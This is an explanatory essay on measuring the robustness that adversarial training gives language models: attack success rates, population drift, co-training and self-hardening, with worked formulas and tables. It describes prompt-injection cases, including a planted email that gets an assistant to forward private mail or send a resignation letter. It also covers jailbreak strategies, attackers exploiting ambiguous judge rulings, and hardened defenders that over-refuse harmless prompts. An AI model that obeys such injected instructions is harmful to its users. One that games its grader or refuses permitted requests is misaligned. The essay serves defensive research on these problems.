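# Measuring robustness gains in adversarial training with held-out attacks

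## Adversarial training and what counts as a gain in robustness

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to attack. Developers expose the model to attacks during training and adjust it so that those attacks stop working. The method began with image classifiers, and companies that build large language models now use it on assistants that read email, browse the web and run code. The *defender* is the model that developers want to harden. The *attacker* is the person, program or other model that writes the attacks.

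After adversarial training, a developer wants to know how much harder the defender has become to attack. The defender's average reward for resisting attacks, recorded in the training log, is an unreliable measure of this because it depends on which attacks were used at each step. It can rise even if the defender is no more robust, and it can stay flat while the defender improves considerably. The developer therefore needs to define a gain in robustness before measuring it.

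### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a user asks an assistant that can send email to summarise her unread mail. One email, from a stranger, contains an instruction to forward her private messages to an outside address. Language models do not reliably separate instructions they should follow from text they should only read, so the assistant may forward the messages. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) test Google's Gemini models on nearly this case in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In a demonstration in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks for an out-of-office reply, but the agent reads a planted email and sends her chief executive a letter of resignation.

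Both are *prompt injections*, texts that make a model follow instructions from a source it should not obey. In a *jailbreak*, the user is the attacker and tries to get help that the model is meant to refuse. The difference matters for training because, as *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, a model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, whereas the email assistant has to ignore the planted instruction and still read the mail around it to finish the summary. An assistant that halts at anything suspicious would resist the stranger's instruction but leave its owner's task unfinished, a failure known as over-refusal.

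A *threat model* describes what the attacker can control, know and access. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, the attacker can plant text in the data that the assistant retrieves but cannot change the user's request. He may guess what the user will ask, but he does not know the private data he is after. While preparing his attack, he can query the model and see its outputs, and in some tests its output probabilities too. These rules determine which attacks are permitted, and any claim about robustness is relative to that set. An attacker who could rewrite the assistant's system instructions would probably do better, but his success would not count here because the threat model does not permit that attack.

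An evaluation also needs a *judge* to decide whether an attack worked. For the email case, the judge can be a short program. Shi and colleagues score 1 if the model calls the target function with the private data in the right format, and 0 otherwise. A model that only prints the call as text scores 0, because printing sends nothing. Harmful answers are harder to recognise than function calls, so researchers who study jailbreaks often use another model as the judge. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier called WildGuard.

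The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal according to the judge. Counting attempts gives a different number from counting cases. Shi and colleagues take the single most successful planted text and report the percentage of simulated conversations in which it extracts the private data. Another common convention counts a test case as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds, so the rate never falls as the attacker gets more tries.

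### One round of training

Most recent work on language models uses reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, a program or another model scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe a round of such training at OpenAI, on a scale they call the largest published for safety. Such training would work as follows for the mailbox.

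1. The training program picks a task (here a mailbox, a request for a summary and a set of tools) and a defender.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go, say the body of one message, and a goal for the attacker, say forwarding private mail.
3. The attacker writes the message. It may try drafts on the defender first, but only the final version counts.
4. Automatic checks reject messages that break the threat model, and the attacker earns nothing for those.
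5. The program inserts the message, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
6. The judge checks whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the summary. Each side gets its reward.
7. The program updates the attacker, the defender or both.

He and colleagues write the defender's reward in step 6 as a product. Let $\Phi_{\text{user}}$ be 1 if the defender completes the user's task and $\Phi_{\text{adv}}$ be 1 if it carries out the attacker's. Then

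$$r_{\text{def}}=\Phi_{\text{user}}\,(1-\Phi_{\text{adv}}),$$

which is 1 only when the summary gets written and the private mail stays put. For step 7 they use an algorithm that runs several attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. If every attempt earns the same reward, the comparison is zero throughout and the reward teaches the defender nothing, so attacks that always fail are a waste of computing time. Developers therefore have a reason to keep changing the attacks. OpenAI, for one, gives priority to those on which its browser agent currently fails.

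### Where the attacks come from

The simplest source of attacks is a fixed set that developers collect before training and use throughout. The attacks may be hand-written templates, as in several earlier defenses that He and colleagues list, or they may come from a trained attacker. He and colleagues train an attacker against the unhardened model, keep every attack that works, and then train the defender on those attacks.

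A frozen attacker model's parameters stay the same during training, but the new attacks it writes can still change. In one comparison, Wallace and colleagues include a frozen attacker that can query the defender and revise its drafts, so a defender that has learned to ignore one kind of message will face others.

In *co-training*, the attacker and defender both learn. Liu and colleagues use one model for both roles, which is self-play in the strict sense. Wallace and colleagues also use the term self-play, but they train a separate attacker against many defenders. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker preliminary training so that the defender does not dominate, and *CoER* (2026) trains each side against past opponents as well as the current one.

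### The min-max objective

All these procedures approximate one mathematical goal. Write $\theta$ for the defender's parameters, $x$ for a task, $\mathcal{A}$ for the set of permitted attacks, and $s(\theta,x,a)$ for the probability that attack $a$ succeeds on task $x$. The aim is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\,s(\theta,x,a)\Big].$$

For a given mailbox and defender, the attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the permitted message most likely to get the private mail out. The developer solves the outer minimization by finding parameters for which even that message seldom works, averaged over mailboxes.

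The formula comes from image classification. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. They then trained on clean and altered images together, regenerating the altered ones against the current network as training progressed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training in min-max form, with the classifier's loss in place of $s$ and $\mathcal{A}$ as the set of all changes below a fixed size per pixel. They concluded that if the inner maximum is small, no permitted change fools the network.

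That conclusion holds only if someone has found the inner maximum, or something close to it. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that they had, because searches from 100,000 random points around an image ended at very similar loss values, without extreme outliers. There is much less assurance of this for text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that gradient-based search over text is still unreliable, because the space of possible prompts is vast and small changes of wording have large, unpredictable effects. Expert humans routinely beat the automated methods.

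Liu and colleagues use game theory to extend the guarantee to language models. Suppose a plain refusal always earns the defender a reward of zero, and unsafe answers earn less. The defender could get zero by refusing everything, so its expected reward must be at least zero at equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its play. If some prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the reward below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium. So every answer at equilibrium is safe. The proof is sound, but "safe" here means only that the reward model scores the answer as safe, and Liu and colleagues concede that real training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. In practice, training produces a defender that does well against the attacks its attacker happened to find.

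### The gain on a stated population

A measurable definition has to name those attacks. An *attack population* $Q$ is a mix of attacks over which one averages a success rate. The gain on $Q$ is

$$G(Q)=\mathrm{ASR}(\text{before},Q)-\mathrm{ASR}(\text{after},Q).$$

If the planted emails in $Q$ succeed 40% of the time before training and 15% after it, $G(Q)$ is 25 percentage points. Both measurements must use the same population, judge and attempt budget, which is the number of tries or amount of computation the attacker may use.

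A change in the attacks, the judge or the budget can produce a false gain. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, collected attacks on a simulated email assistant from 839 contestants. Meta SecAlign, a model that its developers trained against prompt injection, has an ASR below 5% on older benchmarks and 32% on the contest's emails. Taking the "before" figure from the contest and the "after" figure from an older benchmark would therefore show a gain of 27 points or more for a model that had not changed. Switching judges can also produce a false gain, for instance if the first judge counts printed function calls and the second counts only executed ones. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) shows why the budget matters. It compares two versions of a model, trained by different methods, whose ASR under one automated attack is nearly identical at ten steps. Pushing one of them to a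 risk level of 0.5 nonetheless takes roughly 11 trillion more arithmetic operations than pushing the other, a difference that testing at a single budget would miss.

Now take the training log. Let the defender earn 1 when an attack fails and 0 when it succeeds, and let $Q_t$ be the population it meets at step $t$, when its parameters are $\theta_t$. The mean reward is the share of attacks that fail:

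$$\bar R_t = 1-\mathrm{ASR}(\theta_t,Q_t).$$

Subtracting the start of training from the end gives

$$\bar R_T-\bar R_0=\mathrm{ASR}(\theta_0,Q_0)-\mathrm{ASR}(\theta_T,Q_T).$$

This looks like the formula for $G$, except that the population has changed along with the defender. Adding and subtracting $\mathrm{ASR}(\theta_T,Q_0)$ separates the two changes:

$$\bar R_T-\bar R_0=G(Q_0)+\big[\mathrm{ASR}(\theta_T,Q_0)-\mathrm{ASR}(\theta_T,Q_T)\big].$$

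The bracketed term is the difference between how hard the old and new attacks are for the finished defender. It is zero if the attack population stays fixed, but if the population changes, it is zero only by coincidence.

The 2014 image experiment provides the numbers to show this, because Goodfellow and colleagues tested each network on the altered images made to fool the other. The table's entries are error rates, which serve as ASR here, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

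| Altered images made against | Original network | Adversarially trained network | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| the original network | 89.4% | 19.6% | 69.8 |
| the adversarially trained network | 40.9% | 17.9% | 23.0 |

A log that always scored the current network on images made against it would show a drop from 89.4% to 17.9%, an improvement of 71.5 points. That figure is close to the true gain on the original attacks but about three times too large for the later attacks, mostly because the original network already resisted more than half of them.

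When the training attacks are fixed, the log does measure a gain, but only against those attacks. Liu and colleagues trained a defender on a fixed set, and it soon resisted almost all of the attacks in it. On a separate benchmark of adversarially worded harmful requests, the 14-billion-parameter version still had an ASR of 51%, down from 74% before training. They describe this as a failure to generalise, which seems a little harsh for a 23-point improvement, but nobody could have predicted the 51% from the training curve.

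Whether mean reward equals $1-\mathrm{ASR}$ also depends on how the reward is defined. Under the product reward that He and colleagues use, the mean is lower than $1-\mathrm{ASR}$ by the share of runs in which both the attack and the user's task fail. A defender that got better at summarising mail would therefore get a higher reward without resisting any more attacks. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues grade how close an answer comes to a maximally harmful one, so the average grade is not a success rate.

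### Average case and worst case

$G(Q)$ describes average-case robustness, which is the defender's average performance over a stated mix of attacks. Worst-case robustness is its performance against the most damaging attack that the threat model permits. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the problem as finding the worst-case risk over all admissible attacks, which is again the inner maximum. A defender can have excellent average-case robustness and poor worst-case robustness, because an attacker who knows one planted email that works reliably can succeed with that email alone.

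Testing on a held-out attack set, which developers keep out of training and use only for measurement, gives the average attack success rate over that set. A frozen attacker model gives an average over the attacks it tends to write. An adaptive attacker, which adjusts its attacks to the defender under test, gives both an average and a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. That bound can be very informative. Nasr and colleagues tuned attacks to each of 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The "worst-case ASR" that He and colleagues report is the highest success rate among three attacks, so it is also a lower bound. An upper bound requires a formal proof, and Shi and colleagues note that such proofs exist only for small models in toy settings.

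Researchers disagree about how much weight the average deserves. Nasr and colleagues want to know whether a defense holds, not how much effort it takes to break, and they would give little credit to one that a cluster of processors defeats in a day. Shi and colleagues accept that the worst case will stay bad for the foreseeable future and count it as progress when attacks become harder to find and require more resources. The second view is more useful for judging a round of adversarial training, provided the population and the budget are on record, because it treats robustness as a matter of degree. It does not support claims about the worst case, even the claim that it improved. If the best attack that testers find succeeds 60% of the time before training and 10% after it, both figures are only lower bounds on the worst case, and the difference between them does not bound the change in the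 worst case. The drop may mean that the defender became harder to attack or that the second search was weaker.

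## Population drift: why the training curve can mislead

*Population drift* is a change in the attack population during training, and it moves the training curve even if the defender doesn't change. Research on adversarial training does not seem to have a settled name for this effect. *SecPO* (2026), a paper on training against prompt injection, refers to an "evolving distribution of injected inputs". In its procedure, the training program generates each batch of attacks against the latest version of the defender, so the population changes slightly from batch to batch, and over a long run these changes can add up to a large one.

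### Splitting the change by attack family

An *attack family* is a group of attacks that share a method of construction or a strategy. Let $w_t(k)$ be the share of attacks at training step $t$ that belong to family $k$, and let $p_t(k)$ be the success rate of those attacks against the defender at that step. The logged ASR, counted over attempts, is a weighted sum:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_t=\sum_k w_t(k)\,p_t(k).$$

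The weights $w$ describe the attack population, and the rates $p$ describe how well each family works on the defender. Family by family, the earlier split between the defender's gain on the starting attacks and the effect of the changed attacks becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}_T-\mathrm{ASR}_0=\underbrace{\sum_k w_0(k)\,[p_T(k)-p_0(k)]}_{\text{defender}}+\underbrace{\sum_k [w_T(k)-w_0(k)]\,p_T(k)}_{\text{mix}}.$$

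Suppose the email assistant faces three families of attacks: blunt commands, messages that claim authority, and text that imitates the assistant's own reasoning. The numbers below are invented.

| Attack family | Share at start | Share at end | Success at start | Success at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt commands | 20% | 70% | 20% | 5% |
| Claimed authority | 30% | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| Imitated reasoning | 50% | 10% | 80% | 75% |

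The logged ASR starts at $0.2(0.2)+0.3(0.5)+0.5(0.8)=59\%$ and ends at $0.7(0.05)+0.2(0.40)+0.1(0.75)=19\%$. It falls by 40 points, although the defender improved by only 15, 10 and 5 points against the three families. The finished defender's ASR on the starting mix is $0.2(0.05)+0.3(0.40)+0.5(0.75)=50.5\%$. The defender's improvement therefore accounts for 8.5 points of the fall, and the other 31.5 points come from the switch to blunt commands, which rarely worked even at the start. An attacker seeking reward is unlikely to make that switch on its own, but a filter that rejects elaborate messages could cause it, as could a developer who adds a large batch of easy attacks.

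Drift can also cancel out a real gain on the training curve. In the next example, the attacker shifts towards the attacks that work best while the defender gets much better at resisting all of them.

| Attack family | Share at start | Share at end | Success at start | Success at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt commands | 70% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Claimed authority | 20% | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| Imitated reasoning | 10% | 70% | 80% | 42% |

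The logged ASR is 32.0% at the start and 32.6% at the end, so a developer who watched only the curve might well stop the run as a failure. But measured on the starting mix, the ASR falls from 32% to 8.6%. Blunt commands have almost stopped working, and the most dangerous family succeeds about half as often as before.

### Which weights to hold fixed

Both examples held the starting mix fixed, but the drop in ASR attributed to the defender depends on which mix is held fixed. In the first example, the original defender would have had an ASR of 32% on the final mix, compared with 19% for the finished defender. Holding the final mix fixed therefore attributes 13 points of the drop to the defender and 27 to the change in mix.

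Demographers have the same difficulty with death rates. One population may have more deaths per head than another because people of any given age die more often, or because it has more old people, an example that *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) works through. According to *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods, Kitagawa proposed a way to split the difference in 1955, and her version treats the two populations symmetrically. Splits that take one side as the reference are asymmetric, as *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) points out, so a different reference gives a different answer. The symmetric version uses the average of the two ends. In the notation for attacks, the formula that *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives for labour-market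 data becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}_T-\mathrm{ASR}_0=\sum_k \frac{w_0(k)+w_T(k)}{2}\,[p_T(k)-p_0(k)]+\sum_k \frac{p_0(k)+p_T(k)}{2}\,[w_T(k)-w_0(k)].$$

The results for the two examples, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Example | Part | Starting mix fixed | Final mix fixed | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve falls by 40 | Defender | −8.5 | −13.0 | −10.75 |
| | Mix | −31.5 | −27.0 | −29.25 |
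| Curve stays flat | Defender | −23.4 | −35.4 | −29.4 |
| | Mix | +24.0 | +36.0 | +30.0 |

The columns differ because the weights and the rates change together, and neither change alone accounts for the product of the two, called the interaction. In the first example, the interaction is 4.5 points, and the midpoint formula assigns half of it to each part. A developer can also report the interaction separately, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* does in its main specification.

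The midpoint is a sensible way to explain a curve, since it weights both ends of training equally. It is less suitable for a claim about robustness, because the defender never faced the average mix. For such a claim, it is better to name a population and report the gain on it, even though the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The split also requires data that an ordinary training log lacks. A log contains $p_T(k)$ only for families still in use at the end, and $p_0(k)$ only for families that already existed at the start. If the attacker develops a new family halfway through, someone has to run those attacks on the original defender to measure how vulnerable it was. The new family also has zero weight in the starting mix, so when that mix is held fixed, the defender's part excludes whatever the defender learned about the family.

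The formula attributes every change in $p(k)$ to the defender, but $p(k)$ also falls if the attacker gets worse at writing messages in family $k$. If a developer puts all attacks into one family, the mix cannot change, so the formula attributes the entire change in attack success to the defender. Finer families reduce this error, and running the same saved attacks against both versions of the defender removes it.

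### What changes the mix

In co-training, each update to the attacker makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attacks that recently worked, so families with high success rates make up more of the mix. Wallace and colleagues saw this kind of shift. Their attacker first wrote simple commands to disregard earlier instructions and only later used more complex strategies, including text that resembles the defender's own reasoning. The mix can also narrow, as it does for the co-trained attackers in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026).

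**Curricula.** A curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks or attacks come next. OpenAI, for example, prioritizes attacks on which its browser agent currently fails. This keeps adding high-success attacks and removing low-success ones, so the curve makes the defender look less robust than it is. Other rules can make the curve almost uninformative. If the training program picks tasks on which the attack succeeds about half the time, because those offer the most to learn from, the logged ASR will stay near 50% for as long as the program can find such tasks. The useful evidence would then be how hard the program has to search for them, which the curve does not record.

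**Pools of successful attacks.** Some developers collect attacks, keep those that work, train on them and then collect again. The ASR on each new pool starts at 100% because only successful attacks were kept. It falls during training and jumps back up when a new pool arrives, and this sawtooth pattern need not reflect the long-run trend. Part of each fall may also occur without any training. Suppose 1,000 attacks each have a 10% chance of success on any attempt. About 100 will succeed on the first try and enter the pool, but only about 10 of those will succeed on a second try, even if the defender hasn't changed.

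**Validity filters.** If the log counts attacks rejected by the automatic checks as failures, the ASR rises as the attacker learns the rules. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 attacks are invalid at first and 50 later, while valid attacks succeed half the time throughout. The logged ASR then goes from 30% to 47.5% with no change in the defender. Leaving rejected attacks out of the count solves that problem, but developers who tighten a filter mid-run can still remove a whole family of attacks at once. For jailbreaks, Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and merely ask for a translation or similar change, as well as attacks that do not resemble a plausible user's conversation. They also report that their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases, in which a request leads the defender to break the letter of a rule and the checking program marks a violation.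 The high success rate of these cases is weak evidence of how robust the defender is, and filtering them out mid-run would make the curve drop.

**Samplers that discard uniform groups.** Since a group of attempts at one task teaches the defender nothing if they all end the same way, some training programs discard such groups and draw others in their place. If the log covers only the surviving groups, it overstates the success of weak attacks. For an attack that succeeds with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent attempts, the average success rate in surviving groups is

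$$\frac{p-p^{\,n}}{1-p^{\,n}-(1-p)^{n}}.$$

With groups of eight, a true ASR of 20% appears in the log as 24%, and a true ASR of 2% appears as 13%, so a tenfold reduction in successful attacks looks like slightly less than a halving. The logged figure cannot go below 12.5%, because every group the sampler keeps contains at least one success out of eight. The sampler also changes how much each attack family contributes to the logged ASR. It keeps about 99% of groups if the attack works half the time, but only 15% if it works 2% of the time, so attacks that the defender has learned to resist largely disappear from the log. Computing the ASR before the program discards any groups avoids both problems.

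### The two curves in OpenAI's self-play experiments

Wallace and colleagues plot a training curve and a held-out curve for their self-play method. In these controlled experiments, the attacker writes a low-priority message, such as one from a user, to try to make the defender violate a higher-priority instruction, such as one from the system's operator. The attacker starts as an internal model without the usual training to refuse, and the defender starts as one of the smaller GPT-5 models.

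The attacker's training ASR rises and falls over the run. Wallace and colleagues explain that the attacker finds a strategy, the defender learns to resist it, which lowers the ASR, and the attacker then moves on to another. Meanwhile, the defender's average robustness to held-out direct prompt injections climbs in what they call a "roughly monotonic" way. In the weighted sum, the ASR dips when $p(k)$ falls for the family that currently dominates, and recovers when weight shifts to a family against which the defender is still weak. Someone who saw only the training curve could conclude that the defender was improving, getting worse or not changing, depending on when they looked.

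In the comparison with frozen attackers, self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on the held-out tests. Training reward would be a poor basis for that comparison because a more robust defender may still earn less if it faces a stronger attacker.

This is good evidence that the two curves can diverge, but the paper gives no family weights or family success rates for the training attacks, so a reader cannot calculate how much of any dip came from the defender. It describes a series of runs and does not state that both curves come from the same one. The held-out tests are also fairly similar to the training setup. Of the paper's six direct prompt-injection benchmarks, five consist of new attacks that GPT-Red generated, and the sixth comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which people attack one another's prompts.

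### The Red Queen effect

Researchers in competitive co-evolution encountered this problem decades before anyone trained language models against each other. In competitive co-evolution, two populations of programs evolve together, and each program's fitness is its score against current members of the other population. In the mid-1990s, Cliff and Miller worked on pursuit and evasion, using neural networks to control both pursuers and evaders. If the pursuers catch no more evaders than before, they may have stopped improving, or the evaders may have improved just as fast.

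This is called the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay where she is. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) traces the idea to the biologist van Valen. In 1973 he reported that species within a group die out at a constant rate, although one would expect later generations to be better adapted and so less likely to die out. His explanation was that every improvement in one species makes life harder for the others, which adapt in turn.

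Cartlidge and Bullock call graphs of fitness over time "effectively meaningless" because the opponents change from one generation to the next, so the graph compares individuals by a measure that is itself changing unpredictably. That is somewhat too strong for adversarial training, where a log can at least show whether the attacker still finds anything for the defender to learn from. But their argument applies in full to any attempt to infer robustness from the training curve. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) agrees that fitness does not directly reveal how good an individual is when the opponents vary.

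They also describe a possibility worse than a hidden gain, which is that the populations cycle without improving. In rock–paper–scissors, a population that favours paper gives its opponents a reason to favour scissors, which gives the first population a reason to favour rock, and so on. Cartlidge and Bullock simulated two populations of 20 players for 256 generations and found that the best players returned to the same favourite move roughly every 40 generations. Selection always favoured players who did better against current opponents, but nobody became a better player overall. A defender could behave similarly if it forgot how to resist claimed authority while learning to resist imitated reasoning. Its training curve would rise and fall much like the one Wallace and colleagues plot. Their held-out curve counts against this explanation, at least for the kinds of attack the held-out tests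 contain.

Cliff and Miller addressed this by testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of earlier generations, a precursor of the cross-play matrix. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes how Noble and Watson, working on poker, instead kept some opponents constant by adding hand-coded reference strategies to the evolving ones. A held-out attack set also provides fixed opponents, but the defender does not train on them.

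### A shrinking pool of successful attacks

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) gives enough detail to compare training attacks with held-out results round by round. The method trains a model under attack to answer as a copy of itself would if given only the plain harmful request. The copy usually refuses, so the attacked model learns to refuse too, including partway through an answer it has begun.

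Each round starts with about 228,000 attempts to jailbreak the current model, covering 100 harmful requests and five automated methods. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to append to the request, and another, Inpainting, uses prompts that a diffusion language model wrote in advance. A judge model scores the answers. The program keeps the attacks that succeed, up to 16 for each combination of request and method, and trains the model on them. It then discards the attacks and generates new ones against the updated model.

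For the held-out results, the researchers attack 100 different requests from a public benchmark, JailbreakBench. They count a request as broken if any attempt by any of five methods succeeds. The table follows one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

| Rounds of training completed | Attacks retained for next round | Training requests with a successful attack | Main source of successes | Held-out requests broken |
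|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,784 | 99 of 100 | GCG, 40% | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | 1,433 | 98 of 100 | Inpainting, 77% | 90 of 100 |
| 2 | 149 | 47 of 100 | Inpainting, 87% | no full test |
| 3 | 53 | 20 of 100 | GCG, 55% | 22 of 100 |
| 4 | 11 | 9 of 100 | Inpainting, 82% | no full test |
| 5 | no further pool | – | – | 14 of 100 |

The number of retained attacks fell by a factor of about 500, from 5,784 to 11, but this overstates the gain in robustness, since the share of held-out requests that the attacks could break fell by a factor of seven. Most of the discrepancy comes from counting attacks rather than requests. Counted by request, the two sets agree rather well (98 against 90 after the first round, and 20 against 22 after the third). The improvement therefore extends to new requests. It is unclear whether it extends to new kinds of attack, because the held-out test uses largely the same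 methods as training.

The mix of successful attacks drifted between rounds. GCG accounted for 40% of successes against the original model, 6% after one round and 55% after three. Akhondzadeh and colleagues note that each new pool therefore emphasises different failures, and that they would need a comparison run with a fixed pool to show that refreshing the attacks caused the improvement.

The last round shows how misleading a log on such a pool could be. All 11 attacks had worked when the model gave its single most likely answer. During training, the program sampled answers at random, and only one of 180 qualified for the part of training that corrects harmful responses. A log of that round would show almost total resistance to attacks that the researchers had selected because they succeeded. With only one harmful answer to learn from, the model can hardly have learned that resistance during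 the round. The main difference was that the program sampled answers at random instead of taking the most likely one.

An attack family can even be absent from the pool and still succeed on held-out requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also applied their method to a version of Qwen that other researchers had already hardened. GCG never succeeded against this model on the training requests, so the pool contained no GCG attacks. It still succeeded on 6 of the 100 held-out requests.

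The results for a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, show the difference between an emptying pool and robustness more clearly. After seven rounds, the attacks on the training requests yielded one success in about 228,000 attempts, and after eight and nine rounds they yielded two, so by that measure the model had almost nothing left to learn. On the held-out requests, however, the attacks broke 8 out of 100 after seven rounds, 14 after nine and 16 after ten. With 100 requests and a single training run, the increase may be chance, but there is no sign of the further progress that a nearly empty pool might suggest. The paper presents the seventh round as its main Llama result because that round had the lowest held-out figure, so the 8% probably makes the model look somewhat more robust than it is.

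The choice of population matters even without drift. Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained one of the comparison models, a version of Llama, to reproduce fixed safe answers. Between its first and second rounds, Inpainting's success rate on held-out requests fell from 46% to 13%, while the success rate of repeated random alterations of the request rose from 9% to 27%. Whether an average over these two attacks shows a gain or a loss in robustness depends on how much weight each one gets.

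After a third round, none of 227,944 attacks on that model's training requests succeeded, and the held-out attacks succeeded on only 2 of 100 requests. But the model was no longer much use, because it complied with only 3.6% of 250 harmless prompts, many of which merely sound dangerous, compared with 80% for the original Llama. The main Qwen model's compliance on those prompts fell less, from 84% to 31% over five rounds.

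## Self-hardening: when the attacker weakens as the defender trains

The split by attack family doesn't show whether the defender has become stronger or the attacker has become worse at writing attacks. *Self-hardening* is a fall in measured ASR that happens because the attacker weakens, or the defender fits that one attacker, as the two train together. The term doesn't seem to be established in this sense, but researchers have described parts of the effect under other names, including self-consistency, mode collapse and gradient masking.

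Suppose the logged ASR falls from 60% to 10% during co-training, and an unrelated attacker succeeds 60% of the time against the original defender. The made-up numbers below show three situations that would all produce this log.

| Attack success rate | Real gain | Weaker attacker | Defender fitted to its attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final attacker against original defender | 70% | 12% | 70% |
| Original attacker against final defender | 8% | 55% | 15% |
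| Unrelated attacker against final defender | 12% | 55% | 55% |

An attacker that has weakened during training does badly even against the original defender. If the defender has instead overfitted to the attacker, that attacker would still break the original defender, but the final defender has learned to resist little beyond its attacks. Self-hardening is a particular risk when one model is both attacker and defender, when the attacker settles on a few strategies, or when the defender trains against only one kind of attack.

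### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a self-play method from Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. It first rewrites a plain request, harmful or harmless, to mislead the defender, then answers the rewritten request as defender. In each role it begins by writing out reasoning that the other role cannot see. WildGuard, the judge, labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.

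The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless requests. It loses the same amounts when it does the opposite, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's. If both rewards have size 1, the defender's total is as follows.

| Rewritten request | Harmful answer | Harmless answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −2 | 0 | +2 |
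| Harmless | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Both roles also earn a reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns another for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless requests harmless. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win every game by refusing.

Liu and colleagues' theorem that every answer at equilibrium is safe assumes that only unsafe answers score less than a refusal, but the reward they use in training is different. With equal weights, for example, a harmful answer to a request that WildGuard labels harmless scores 0, no worse than a refusal. The format and rewriting rewards also stop the game from being zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as soft versions of rules about what each role may write, and the theorem then applies exactly only as the penalty for breaking the rules becomes infinite.

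Even an exact equilibrium could be useless in practice. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the theorem's assumptions also allow an equilibrium in which the defender refuses everything. This happens if the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer would earn more than a refusal. In one of Liu and colleagues' own experiments, the defender moved partway towards refusing everything. After self-play training without private reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 53% of harmless requests worded to look like attacks, down from 98% before training. With private reasoning, it complied with 85%.

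The defender's harmlessness rate can rise during training because the defender is improving or because the attacker is getting worse. Liu and colleagues credit the defender. Its rate settles near 100%, which they take as a sign that it is close to the safe behaviour the theorem describes, and they call the steady improvement "complementary evidence" that their method finds new attacks and adapts to them. But there are reasons to expect the attacker to get worse when the two roles share weights.

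*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that using a single set of parameters for both attacker and defender entangles their objectives and can lead to degenerate results, such as an attacker that refuses to write attacks. The paper also argues that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted correctly is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

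AdvGame also drops the zero-sum reward. Paulus and colleagues note that if the attacker earns whatever the defender loses, it can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. An attacker that finds this shortcut has little incentive to look for real jailbreaks. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This fix is sensible, but it means AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its reward as well as its separate weights, so comparing the two cannot show how much harm sharing weights does.

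La Malfa and colleagues try to derive the damage from the training update. Let $y_A$ be an attack, $y_D$ the defender's answer, $r$ the defender's reward and $\pi_\theta$ the shared model. They average the following quantity over attacks and answers to get the combined update:

$$r(y_A,y_D)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_D\mid y_A)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_A)\big].$$

If the defender resists, $r$ is positive, so the update makes the safe answer more likely and the failed attack less likely. If the attack succeeds, $r$ is negative and both effects reverse. Each half of the update suits its own role, but La Malfa and colleagues argue that the halves conflict because they change the same parameters, and that the model settles into a compromise in which the attacker no longer puts real pressure on the defender. They call this self-consistency.

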